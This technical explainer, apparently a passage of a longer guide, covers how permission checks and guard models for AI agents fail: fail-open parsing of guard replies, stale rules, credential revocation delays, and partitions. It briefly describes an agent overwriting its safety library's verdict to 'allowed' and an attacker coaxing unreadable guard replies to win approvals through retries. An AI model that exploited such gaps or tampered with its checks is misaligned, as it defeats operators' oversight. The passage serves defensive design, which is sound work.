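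Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies the idea to agents that start other agents. The parent agent regularly issues a signed heartbeat, and each sub-agent must attach a recent one to its requests. The receiving service checks it with a stored key and its own clock. If an operator shuts the parent down, its sub-agents lose access within

maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

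With a heartbeat every ten seconds, Deochake puts the worst case at 40 seconds of continued access, whereas an ordinary one-hour access token could keep working for up to an hour. The receiving service enforces the limit, so the sub-agents don't have to cooperate. In tests with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, none made a successful tool call after losing permission, even when malicious instructions had bypassed the agents' other safeguards.

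The same mechanism also stops agents that have done nothing wrong because, as Deochake points out, the receiving service can't distinguish a partition from a withdrawal. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design that blocks every action once a partition outlasts its time limit, acknowledges that an attacker who can keep the network down can halt every affected agent. It recommends backup routes to the service that renews permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that short-lived credentials are a poor fit for long-running agents because the credentials need constant renewal.

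How much renewal costs depends on how busy the agent is. In Gray and Cheriton's model, if a machine makes R reads a second and its lease lasts t seconds, the share of reads that still require contact with the server is

1 / (1 + R × t)

The test system made 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cut the share to about 10%. With the same lease, a shop gateway that handles one call a minute would still have to contact head office for 86% of its calls. It would do better if it had a longer lease or renewed the lease in the background so that customers didn't have to wait.

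### When the clock is wrong

A lease is only as reliable as the clocks that time it. If the gateway's clock runs slow or head office's runs fast, the gateway can keep using its permission after head office treats it as expired. Gray and Cheriton note that the opposite errors only add traffic, because the gateway then stops too soon.

A lease expressed as a duration is less sensitive to clock errors. If the lease reads "valid until noon" and the gateway's clock is five minutes behind, it lasts five minutes too long. If it reads "valid for ten minutes", only the clock's speed matters, and a clock running 1% slow adds about six seconds. The gateway should also subtract the time the lease took to arrive and a margin for clock error. Neither kind of lease would expire if the clock stopped, so the gateway should refuse to use its lease if its clock fails.

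A limit on the number of calls, unlike a time-based lease, doesn't depend on a clock. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares the two. Under a lease of t seconds, an agent that makes v calls a second can make up to v × t calls after its permission is withdrawn, so faster agents can do more damage. Under a budget of n calls, it can make at most n. In the paper's simulation, a fast agent made 6,000 forbidden calls under a 60-second lease and 50 under a 50-call budget. The simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic, but the difference matters for software that can act hundreds of times a minute.

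A call budget has the opposite weakness, because an agent that makes one call a day could keep using a 50-call budget for seven weeks after losing permission. The shop can set both limits and end the permission when either runs out. For example, a ten-minute lease with a budget of five refunds would reduce the $800 exposure above to $200.

### A limit shared between isolated gateways

Suppose the shop lets its agents issue up to $1,000 a day in small refunds without a person's approval, and four gateways enforce the limit using a shared running total. If a partition isolates the gateways from each other and from head office, each counts only its own refunds. Each applies the rule correctly to its incomplete total and can allow $1,000 in refunds before it reaches the limit, so the shop may pay out $4,000.

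The shop can prevent this by giving each gateway $250 of the limit in advance. The total then can't exceed $1,000 however long the partition lasts, because each gateway can enforce its own share without spending data from the others.

Dividing the limit between gateways means some valid refunds have to wait. Suppose 15 customers at one gateway and two at each of the other three request $40 refunds. The total is $840, which a single shared limit would allow. But under its own limit, the busy gateway can issue only six refunds, worth $240, and must turn away nine customers. The other three gateways issue $240 between them and leave $510 unused.

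The shop can reduce this loss by giving busier gateways a larger share or by moving unused money between gateways while the network still works. A gateway giving up $100 must reduce its own share before the other gateway adds the money, because in the reverse order both could spend the same $100. If the message gets lost after the first gateway's reduction, the shop temporarily has $100 less to spend.

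Head office must also be careful about reclaiming money from a gateway it has lost contact with, since that gateway may still be issuing refunds. If each share comes with a lease, head office can wait for the lease to expire and then reassign whatever the gateway could not have spent. It won't know how much the gateway spent until the link returns, so it has to assume the gateway spent the whole $250.

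A shop that finds the refusals too expensive could give each gateway $400 instead. The shop could then pay out at most $1,600, which may be acceptable for refunds. For a legal limit or a fixed bank balance, the shares should add up to no more than the real total.

### When the call went out and no reply came

A partition can also cut the gateway off from the payment system. If the link breaks after the gateway sends an approved $40 refund but before a reply arrives, a retry may pay the customer twice, as after any tool timeout. But the request may never have arrived, so assuming success could leave the customer with nothing. The gateway should record the outcome as "unknown" until it can confirm whether the refund went through.

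*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, tests a way to handle this. It covers the lost replies, partial changes and delayed reads described earlier, as well as conflicts in which another program changes the data before the agent's call arrives. The method puts a small program, or wrapper, around each tool. When a result is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended change has happened. The check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the wrapper resends the call only after "false".

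The check has to cover the whole change. If the task is to record an invoice, finding that a row exists isn't enough, because the row may lack the amount. Each kind of action therefore needs its own check.

Mansoor and colleagues ran 300 trials with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on simulated tools, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the low, medium and high fault levels, 5%, 20% and 35% of calls timed out after the tool had received them. Other faults also became more common as the level rose. The table compares agents that retried immediately with agents that checked first.

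| Task and fault level | Completed, immediate retry | Completed, check first | Duplicates, immediate retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

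The completion figures leave out much of the damage. With many faults, agents that retried immediately completed 96% of the invoice tasks but duplicated an action in 76% of them. Similarly, the customer task's formal test of success checks the account's status and activation date but not the number of messages, so a run could pass after sending the customer two welcome messages.

The drop in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The tests covered only two simulated tasks and one model, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to real payment systems, but the direction of the effect is consistent and the reason for it is clear.

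A separate test on the customer task compared three methods. Retrying immediately completed about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Checking first and retrying only if necessary completed 72% and produced duplicates in 28%, while checking and never retrying completed 80% and produced duplicates in 20%. The difference between the last two methods is small and may be due to chance. It is plausible, though, because a check can read old data and return "false" for a payment that has gone through, and a retry then pays the customer again.

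### Making a repeated request safe

An idempotency key, which is a label that the gateway attaches to the refund request, removes most of this danger. The payment system stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the payment system returns the stored result instead of paying again. The gateway can safely resend the request without knowing what happened to the first one.

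This works only if the payment system supports such keys and stores them for longer than the partition lasts. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the link returns after 30, the system will treat a repeated request as new. Without key support, the gateway has to rely on checking first, which can fail because the original request may still be in progress when the check returns "false".

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the software recalculates the key after a restart, the retry may fall into the next block and get a different key. The model may also reword a message before sending it again, which changes the key. If a customer is owed $40 for each of two broken lamps, two identical refund requests in the same block would share a key, and the customer would be paid only once.

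The shop can avoid these problems by creating one key for each item it refunds and saving that key before the first attempt. If the agent proposes the refund again, as the agents Xu and colleagues tested often did after a timeout, the gateway can look up the item and reuse its key. The gateway should also count the $40 against its share of the daily limit as soon as it sends the request, and add it back to the limit only if it confirms that the payment didn't happen.

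### When the link returns

When the gateway reconnects to head office, it should keep holding its calls at first. It should fetch the current rules and any withdrawn permissions, since a held refund may no longer be allowed. Next, it should resolve the payments whose outcome is unknown and report what it spent, so that head office can correct the shared total. Then it should send the held calls for new verdicts.

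Head office has to keep resending its updates until every gateway confirms them. Gilbert and Lynch describe a system in which a central machine numbers each change and resends it until all the others have acknowledged it. Machines may return old values during a partition. But once the network has delivered every message for longer than a fixed time, reads can no longer return values older than the last change made before that period began. The shop could wait for that time to pass before it lets the gateways resume large refunds.

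## Malformed output: a check whose answer cannot be used

A security check can return a response on time that the enforcement point cannot use. This rarely happens with rule engines, because ordinary code produces their output in a fixed format. But a guard model generates text, which may not contain a verdict.

Suppose the shop's enforcement point sends the $40 refund to the guard model to be checked. The model should reply with a short message in JSON, a common text format for data, whose `verdict` field holds "allow", "deny" or "ask", but it can return several other things.

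| Form | Example | How it can lead to a bad refund |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | Nothing at all | The code looks for an objection and finds none |
| Invalid or truncated JSON | `{"verdict": "allow", "condit` | A repair tool closes the bracket and drops the condition |
| Unknown label | "probably fine" | The code blocks only on "deny" |
| Missing field | A reason but no verdict | The code fills in "allow" as a default |
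| Refusal to judge | "I can't help with this request" | The code finds no "deny" in the sentence |
| Well-formed but wrong | "allow" for a fraudulent request | The code follows the verdict |

Refusals to judge are the most suspicious of these. Language models are trained to decline harmful requests, so a guard model may refuse to process a threatening email when it should only classify it. The most dangerous messages are then the most likely to go unclassified.

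A parser, the code that turns a reply into data, can catch every form in the table except the last. If the guard model returns a correctly formatted "allow" for a fraudulent refund, only another check or a person can stop the refund.

### What 40 agent systems do with a model's reply

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on how programs handle these replies. It covers 496 call sites, which are places in the code where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The call sites come from 40 popular open-source agent systems, including coding agents, browser agents and personal assistants.

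Reading code shows which safeguards exist, but a missing safeguard leaves no trace. The researchers therefore drew up two lists for each call site, one of the conditions it should enforce (the expected contract) and one of the conditions it does enforce (the implemented contract). Four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, did the work separately:

1. The first read the code and described what the call site has to achieve, leaving out how the code does it.
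2. The second saw only this description and listed the conditions needed to prevent failures.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions it enforces.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

The second agent never saw the code because anyone who reads the code first tends to overlook the same things its programmer did. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgements about the agents' work.

The code fell short on 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions. Although 82% of call sites had checks in code both before and after the request, only 5.3% met every expected condition. Many programs check that a reply is readable but not that its content is acceptable.

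Weng and colleagues classed 146 of the 1,697 gaps as fail-open handling, in which the program accepts an invalid reply or replaces it with a default. These gaps appeared in 30 of the 40 systems. In 130 cases, the code allowed the behaviour that the expected condition forbids, and 57 of these cases were fail-open handling.

Few of the 146 gaps did harm on their own. The researchers found a complete path from a bad reply to a harmful effect for 23 of them. Fixing the fail-open gap would have left that path unchanged in 22 of those cases and narrowed it in the other, because an attack can work through a readable reply, which a rule against empty replies doesn't stop.

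These numbers probably understate the danger for security checks. Most of the call sites do other work, such as writing reports or choosing the next tool. Only 72 of the 917 traced outputs are judgments that control what the program does next. The search for harmful paths also left out gaps that need a non-default setting, including those in any security check that users have to turn on themselves.

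The percentages also depend on which conditions count as expected, and other analysts might choose somewhat differently. The individual cases don't have this problem because anyone can read the code.

### Gemini CLI, STORM and Skyvern

The optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses a language model to assess whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The function that reads the answer can finish in six ways, and five of them allow the call, so empty, unreadable and failed replies are treated as approvals. If a tool has no policy, the call is assessed against an empty one.

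Two later guards in Gemini CLI block the call when a check reports an error. They don't catch these failures because the function has already turned the error into an approval, so the call goes through.

A copy of Gemini CLI's settings list on Mintlify shows what is probably the same check as off by default, so the fault affects users who turned it on for extra protection. Gemini CLI's separate rule engine is stricter than this check, which allows a call when the model's judgement is missing. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* documentation, the rule engine denies a call that needs the user's approval when the program runs without a user.

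STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an article about it, asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests "Yes." or "No." with a numbered reason, but the code only checks whether the reply starts with "No". A lowercase "no" therefore approves the topic, as does a refusal such as "I can't discuss this", while "Nothing wrong with this topic" rejects it. A mistake usually does little harm when the result is an article, but if the same check controlled a refund tool, any malformed reply that didn't start with "No" would approve a refund.

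The fault in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, comes later in the process. Its policy engine returned a clear denial in every test run, but the code that performs the clicks never read it, and an attacker's click went through in four of five runs. A better parser would not help, because the denial was already well formed.

Weng and colleagues reported to the maintainers all 38 faults they triggered in tests, including Skyvern's. They also sent patches, which stopped the original attack in every case. They don't say whether they reported the gaps in Gemini CLI and STORM, and no fix for Gemini CLI appears to be public.

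### What is lost when an error becomes a verdict

When the shop's guard model returns half a sentence, the code that reads it can report that the check failed, how it failed, and whether a retry might help. If the code passes on only "allow" or "deny", that information is lost.

An error recorded as "allow" does the most damage. Because the error looks like a verdict, the enforcement point can't apply the action's failure rule. The audit log shows an approval that the check never gave, and no alert goes out.

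If the code records an error as "deny", the refund is blocked, but the agent may then wrongly tell the customer that the lamp doesn't qualify. False denials in the log also inflate the shop's estimate of q, the chance that a working check would refuse a call. Suppose the guard model correctly denies 10 of 1,000 requests for $40 refunds and sends 20 unreadable replies, which the code records as denials. The shop would then estimate q at 3% instead of 1%. Because the break-even point for this refund was about 2.4%, the shop would start holding refunds during outages even though paying them would be cheaper.

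AI Agent Assembly's *Handle decisions and errors* describes a small toolkit that gives denials their own error type, so a program can tell a denial from a failed check. But one setting covers every tool, and by default it lets a call proceed when its check fails.

### How XACML keeps errors separate

Designers of access-control systems faced this problem long before guard models existed. XACML, the OASIS language for access rules, gives a decision service four possible answers. OASIS defines them in version 3.0 roughly as follows:

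- **Permit** and **Deny** are ordinary verdicts.
- **NotApplicable** means that no rule covers the request.
- **Indeterminate** again means that the service could not decide.

The difference between the last two is useful in practice. A Gemini CLI tool without a policy is a case of NotApplicable, since nothing has broken and somebody just hasn't written a rule. OASIS recommends adding a rule that denies such requests, and warns that if a system treats NotApplicable as permission, a small spelling mismatch can open access. For example, the shop's rule for `refund_order` would never match a tool named `refund-order`.

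A request often goes through several checks, so XACML also defines how to combine their answers when some fail. Version 3.0 labels each failure with the answers the failed check could have given. For example, if a rule that can only deny requests fails, its label includes Deny but not Permit.

Suppose the shop treats its rule engine and guard model as two XACML policies and combines them with deny-overrides, a method in which one Deny outweighs any number of Permits. Now suppose the guard model fails on the $40 refund.

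| Rule engine | What the guard model could have returned | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Anything | Deny |
| Permit | Only Permit | Permit |
| Permit | Only Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit | Either | Indeterminate |

In the first row, the shop can refuse the refund immediately, because no answer from the guard model could have changed the outcome. Nor could any answer have changed the Permit in the second row. The failure matters only in the last two rows, where the missing answer could have been a Deny. A guard model that looks for fraud falls in one of those rows, so its failure leaves the refund undecided even though the rule engine approved it.

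The XACML committee took years to settle how to handle policies that fail to evaluate. In 2008, a participant in its OASIS mailing list argued that the result of a failed policy should record whether all its rules had the same effect. According to a 2011 message on the same list, deny-overrides in version 2.0 could not return Indeterminate, and the committee had decided to remove this anomaly.

Version 3.0 also offers two methods that never return Indeterminate and whose names are easy to misread. Under "permit-unless-deny", the shop in the example pays the refund because the failed guard model did not return a Deny. The shop also pays under "deny-unless-permit", although the name sounds stricter, because a single Permit from the rule engine is enough. It would pay even if the guard model had worked and returned a Deny. A shop that wants to require approval from every check should use deny-overrides.

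By default, an XACML rule that looks for information missing from the request gets an empty list instead of an error. If the request leaves out the fraud flag, the shop's rule against flagged accounts won't refuse it. To get an Indeterminate result, the rule's author must set `MustBePresent` to true.

The decision service also leaves the labels out of its response, so the enforcement point receives only a plain Indeterminate, without the list of answers that were possible. It may also receive a code for the cause, such as a syntax error or missing information. If information was missing, the enforcement point can add it and resend the request. The decision service must not request anything the enforcement point has already supplied, so this exchange can't go on forever.

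The next step depends on the type of enforcement point. A "deny-biased" one refuses access unless the decision is Permit, and a "permit-biased" one allows access unless the decision is Deny. Both may first repeat the request or consult another decision service. The bias is a property of the enforcement point, not the action, so although XACML preserves the error, the shop still needs its own failure rules to decide what to do about a particular refund.

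### A strict format for verdicts

The shop can prevent most malformed replies by limiting what the guard model can write. Many model suppliers offer structured output, which restricts a reply to a format the customer defines. ccgate (2026), a small open-source permission check for coding agents, uses it to get one of three answers from Claude Haiku: allow, deny or fallthrough. Requests for structured output are still unusual. Weng and colleagues found 59 conditions that ask for it, compared with 557 that try to extract or clean up the usable part of a reply afterwards.

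Even with structured output, a reply can hit its length limit halfway through. A model that may answer only "allow" or "deny" also has to return one of them when it can't judge the request. The shop should therefore add an "unable" label, which the enforcement point records as no verdict.

Son's gateway avoids parsing by comparing the scores that the guard model gives to "Safe" and "Dangerous" as its next word, instead of having it write an answer. This can't produce broken JSON, but one score will nearly always be higher, so the gateway gets a verdict even if the model was about to write a refusal. Such a gateway could check the combined probability of the two words, and record no verdict if the model strongly favoured some other word.

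Once a reply arrives, the shop's enforcement point should read it in this order:

1. Parse the whole reply as a single JSON object. Reject it if it ends early or names the same field twice.
2. Require every field, and never fill in a default.
3. Accept the verdict only if it is exactly "allow", "deny" or "ask".
4. Confirm that the reply belongs to the waiting call, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.
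5. If the verdict comes with a condition, make sure the enforcement point can carry it out.

Any reply that fails a step counts as no verdict. The software that contacts the guard model should attach the identifier and fingerprint itself, because a language model may copy a long string incorrectly.

The last step follows XACML, in which an enforcement point may act on a Permit only if it understands and can fulfil every obligation attached to it. Suppose the guard model allows a message on condition that the enforcement point removes the customer's address. An older version of the enforcement point that can't do this and reads only the word "allow" will send the address.

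The reply must also come directly from the check. In one of Son's examples, an agent changes its safety library's result to "allowed" with one line of code. The altered result is well formed, so a strict parser accepts it.

The drawback of strict parsing is that it rejects replies like those that Park and colleagues' tolerant parser recovered. A parser can safely ignore differences that can't alter the verdict, such as a trailing space. But searching a longer reply for a verdict word is dangerous, because "this should not be allowed" contains "allow".

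Codewhale, a coding agent in the call-site study, runs part of a model's reply as Python code if it finds a certain marker anywhere in the text. In one test, the model refused an attacker's request but mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

All the shop's checks should share one parser, because separate copies become inconsistent. The developers of GPT Researcher, another system in the study, had fixed a fault in two of the places where the system displays a model's text, but missed a third, where an attacker's script ran in all five tests.

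### One retry

A malformed reply is often an accident, so the enforcement point should retry the check once if the action's total time limit permits. As with timeouts, a retry helps less when whatever caused the first failure is likely to cause another.

If a long email pushed the guard model's first reply past its length limit, an identical request will probably fail again, so the retry should allow a longer reply or request only the verdict. If the guard model refused to judge the email, it will usually refuse again, and a different guard model is more likely to return a verdict. The new request shouldn't include the broken reply, which may contain instructions that the guard model copied from an attacker's email.

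More retries would give an attacker more chances. Suppose a fraudster writes an email that makes the guard model return an unreadable reply on 70% of attempts, "deny" on 25% and "allow" on 5%. The enforcement point retries only after an unreadable reply and holds the refund if it runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that the fraudulent refund gets an "allow" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.5% |
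| 5 | 13.9% |
| Unlimited | 16.7% |

Even one retry noticeably raises the fraudster's chances, but the shop accepts this because the retry lets many honest requests go through. For the $4,000 refund, the shop could skip the retry and send the request to a staff member with a note that the guard model gave no usable answer.

### Passing on the cause

If the retry also fails, the enforcement point should record "no verdict" and the cause, then apply the failure rule for the action. The right response can depend on the cause. For example, if empty replies suddenly affect hundreds of unrelated customers, the supplier probably has a fault. Few of those requests will be fraudulent, so the shop can pay the $40 refunds up to its limit for the outage.

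When only one request gets a refusal or a truncated reply, the customer's own text may have caused it, so the shop should hold that refund and have a person read the email. It should hold outgoing messages in both cases, since no other check screens them before they go out.

The log should keep the unreadable reply so staff can find out what went wrong. The agent should learn only that the check failed and that the refund is waiting, because the reply may contain text from an attacker. The agent can then truthfully tell the customer that the shop is still reviewing the request.

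## Stale policy: a check that applies old, missing or corrupted rules

A check that applies old rules gives the enforcement point no sign that it has failed, unlike a check that returns an unreadable reply. If a shop lowers its limit for refunds without human approval from $100 to $25 but the rule engine still uses the old limit, the engine will allow a $40 refund, and even the audit log will show an ordinary approval.

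To catch this, the shop has to compare the rules behind each verdict with the rules now in force. Every verdict should include the version number of its rules and the time when the decision service last confirmed that this version was current. The date of the last edit can't replace the confirmation time, because rules that nobody has changed for a year may still be correct. Version numbers also let staff search the log afterwards for every refund that an engine approved under the old limit.

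### Where old permissions survive

| Where the old permission sits | Example | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Cached verdict | The gateway reuses an "allow" for five minutes | When the cached entry expires |
| Copied rule file | The rule engine downloads the rules every five minutes | At the next successful download |
| Access token | The agent carries a signed pass that lasts an hour | When the pass expires |
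| Earlier approval | A manager approves a refund, then the bank reverses the customer's payment | When somebody checks the facts again |
| Running session | An agent keeps the settings it loaded at the start | When the session reloads them or ends |

Access tokens, which are digital passes, often last longest. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a security company's study of Microsoft's login service, explains why. The service that receives a token checks its signature, expiry time and permissions without contacting the service that issued it. If an administrator disables an account, a token already issued for it can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

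A running session can also keep using old settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions used to stay in auto mode until they ended, even if an administrator had turned that mode off. Running sessions now leave auto mode when the new setting reaches them. Similarly, if a user switches modes while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code discards the result if the new mode wouldn't have required that check.

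As with a lease, the faster an agent works, the more calls it can make after its permission is withdrawn. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute can make up to 100 if the gateway caches verdicts for five minutes, and about three if it caches them for ten seconds. With the shorter cache, the gateway queries the decision service up to 30 times as often, which a rule engine that answers in a millisecond can easily handle.

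Delays in different places add up. Suppose the rule engine downloads new rules every five minutes and the gateway caches verdicts for five minutes. If a manager withdraws the permission just after a download, the engine can still issue an "allow" almost five minutes later, and the gateway can reuse it for another five. The agent can therefore keep acting on the withdrawn permission for nearly ten minutes, or 200 calls. The gateway should measure a verdict's age from when the engine last confirmed its rules, because measuring from when the verdict arrived would count only about half of this delay.

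### Old allows, old denials and maximum ages

An old "allow" lets through an action that the shop has since forbidden, and an old "deny" blocks one that it has since permitted. People usually notice a wrong "deny" sooner because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, customers complain about refusals, but it still takes time to clear. Microsoft warns that after an administrator disables and re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

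The shop can set a maximum age for each kind of verdict by deciding how much it is willing to lose after a rule change. Let L be that amount, n the number of calls a minute that the old rules would decide wrongly, and h the loss from each. The maximum age in minutes is then

L / (n × h)

If a single wrong decision costs more than L, the enforcement point needs a fresh verdict every time. The table assumes L is $200 and reuses the invented losses from the cost rule, with H for an old "allow" and C for an old "deny".

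| Action | Wrongly allowed calls | Maximum age of an "allow" | Wrongly denied calls | Maximum age of a "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 1 a minute at $50 | 4 minutes | 20 a minute at $1 | 10 minutes |
| Refund $40 | 1 every 2 minutes at $40 | 10 minutes | 2 a minute at $1 | 100 minutes |
| Refund $4,000 | Any, at $4,000 | Fresh verdict only | 1 an hour at $5 | 40 hours |
| Suspend a stolen account | 1 every 10 minutes at $30 | About an hour | Any, at $500 | Fresh verdict only |

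The main danger is applying an old "allow" to the large refund or an old "deny" to the suspension. A single cache lifetime for all verdicts would be either dangerously long for one of these two or needlessly short for the others.

The least reliable figure is n, because the shop has to guess how many bad calls will arrive after a change it hasn't made yet. If it tightens a rule in response to an attack, n will be well above normal, so it should err toward shorter "allow" limits. Old denials are easier to handle, because the enforcement point can query the rule engine again before it refuses anything based on a cached "deny". Denials are rare enough that this adds little work, although an attacker could add more by sending many forbidden requests.

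A verdict that has passed its maximum age counts as "no verdict", with "stale rules" as the cause. The enforcement point first requests a fresh verdict. If it can't get one, it applies the failure rule for that action, much as an expired lease ends local decisions during a partition. The age limit makes an otherwise silent failure detectable, so the shop's other rules can handle it.

### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

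A maximum age still lets some calls run under old rules. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google gets a stronger guarantee for particular changes. The Zanzibar system stores and checks permissions for Google Drive, YouTube, Calendar and many other services. It holds more than two trillion permission entries, keeps copies in over 30 locations, and handles more than 10 million queries a second. Reading from a nearby copy is fastest, but that copy may be slightly out of date.

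Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add confidential figures to it. Bob was entitled to read the old version, but if Zanzibar checks his access against permissions from before his removal, he can read the new figures. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It can also arise when a system applies two changes in the wrong order. If Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it, a check that includes Charlie's change but not Alice's would let Bob read the documents.

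Zanzibar prevents this with a small token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

1. When Charlie saves his changes, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie with a timestamp later than Bob's removal.
2. The document service stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie along with its request.
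4. Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the zookie, so it sees that Alice has removed Bob.

This depends on timestamps that follow the true order of changes, even when different machines make them. Google's database, Spanner, provides those.

The zookie sets only a minimum freshness, so Zanzibar can use any newer data it has nearby. Once a zookie is more than ten seconds old, a local copy is nearly always recent enough. About 99% of checks used zookies that old, and their median response time peaked at roughly 3 milliseconds in the sample week. Zanzibar also caches results, but it labels each with the time of the data used to compute it, so it doesn't use a result from older data to answer a request that needs newer data.

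The shop could use the same idea for stolen accounts. When staff flag an account, the shop stores a token in the customer's record, and every later refund request for that customer includes that token. A rule engine with data older than the token must then fetch the update or return no verdict.

The token helps only if it is attached to the record being checked. A lower refund limit affects every order, so there is no single record to attach a token to. The shop would have to send the token to every gateway, which is as hard as sending them the new limit. General rules like this one therefore still need a maximum age. The token also doesn't guarantee that Bob loses all access immediately. For a short time, he may still be able to open documents that nobody has changed since his removal.

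### Pushing withdrawals to the gateways

The shop can also send out each change as it happens. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this. A service that manages accounts sends a signed message to the services that rely on it when, for example, somebody ends a session, a password changes or an account's risk level rises. The standard covers "robotic users" as well as human ones, so a message can be about an agent's account.

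One type of message gives the new value when a detail in a token changes. The standard's example is a user's role, but the shop could send its $25 refund limit in the same way. The message can also include the time of the change, so the gateway can calculate how long after the change the message arrived.

If no message arrives, either nothing has changed or the connection has broken. To help distinguish the two, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft that sets minimum requirements for these systems, requires senders to return a test message on request. The shop's gateway could request one every minute and measure the age of its permissions from the last test message it received. Liu and colleagues found that a relay can acknowledge a withdrawal that its gateways never receive, so the test message has to reach the gateway itself.

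The draft is not yet final. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that the working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review. Olivier, writing for the foundation, says the same group is extending its standards to AI agents.

Microsoft uses this approach in Entra, its login service. Tokens normally last an hour, but sessions that support pushed withdrawals can have tokens that last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on messages to end access early. Microsoft says the most urgent events, such as a disabled account, can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day. The shop's new refund limit is most like a policy change, so it could also take up to a day. Administrators can make a change take effect sooner by revoking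 the affected user's sessions.

ERNW tested this and found that 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect supported pushed withdrawals. The delays varied by service, and the last column shows what they mean for an agent that makes 20 calls a minute.

| Where the agent has access | Typical delay after a withdrawal | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds | 3 to 13 |
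| Exchange | Up to 5 minutes | 100 |
| Services without pushed withdrawals | Up to 90 minutes | 1,800 |

ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these delays are rough. Rules about network location took effect immediately in every test. The service checks the address of each request against its own copy of those rules, so no message has to arrive first.

Even a service that supports pushed withdrawals applies them only if the program requests a token that allows them. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often didn't, so a company should check which tokens its agents receive.

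Long-lived tokens depend on withdrawal messages arriving. If one never reaches a service, an agent with a 28-hour token could make 33,600 more calls. Microsoft experimented with very short-lived tokens and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. For the shop, pushed withdrawals should shorten the usual delay, and a maximum age should limit the damage when a message is lost.

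*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would cancel all of a user's tokens. This would save time in an emergency, but the request goes only to the service that issues the tokens. Services that check tokens locally would keep accepting them until they received a message about the cancellation or the tokens expired.

### Missing and corrupted rules

A rule engine that can't read its rules at startup should not run. If it runs with an empty list, it will deny everything when the list is meant to contain permitted actions, and allow everything when the list is meant to contain forbidden ones. Either result looks like a real verdict. If the engine stays off, the enforcement point gets no verdict and can apply the right failure rule to each action.

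If a new rule file is unreadable, an engine that is already running has the better option of keeping the last valid version and alerting staff. Zanzibar's servers similarly choose a configuration version that all of them have already loaded, so they can keep answering when they can't read the configuration store.

The last valid version needs limits of its own:

- It must have a maximum age. Otherwise anyone who can corrupt the updates can keep the $100 refund limit in force indefinitely.
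- It must not restore permissions that the shop has withdrawn. The shop should keep withdrawals in a separate list and apply them on top of whichever rule file is in use.
- The engine should reject any file with a lower version number than its current one, because an old file still has a valid signature. If the shop wants to go back to earlier rules, it can publish them again under a new number.

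A readable file can also be wrong. If a fault cuts off the second half, the remaining rules may load normally without the one that blocks flagged accounts. Before the engine switches to a new file, it should run test requests with known answers against it. For example, a $40 refund should now return "ask", and a refund to a flagged account should return "deny". The engine should run these tests even when the shop's own software produced the file.

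### What Cloudflare changed after its November 2025 outage

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a faulty bot-detection file that its own systems had generated. According to Prince, engineers changed the access permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query on that database rebuilt the file every five minutes. The query didn't specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits of a visitor's request, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

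Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one crashed and returned error pages. The older one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many real people. The crash did far more damage, but it was obvious. The zeros were wrong but correctly formatted, as a verdict from stale rules can be.

The cause was hard to find because Cloudflare had updated only part of the database. Each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran, so the network recovered and then failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence.

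Visitors began to see errors at 11:28. By 13:37 the engineers were working to restore an earlier version of the file, and at 14:30 they sent a good version to the whole network, which ended most of the disruption. If the software had kept using the last file it could read, traffic would probably have continued, with bot scores based on data a few hours old. That delay would matter little for bot detection, but it could be too long for a list of stolen accounts.

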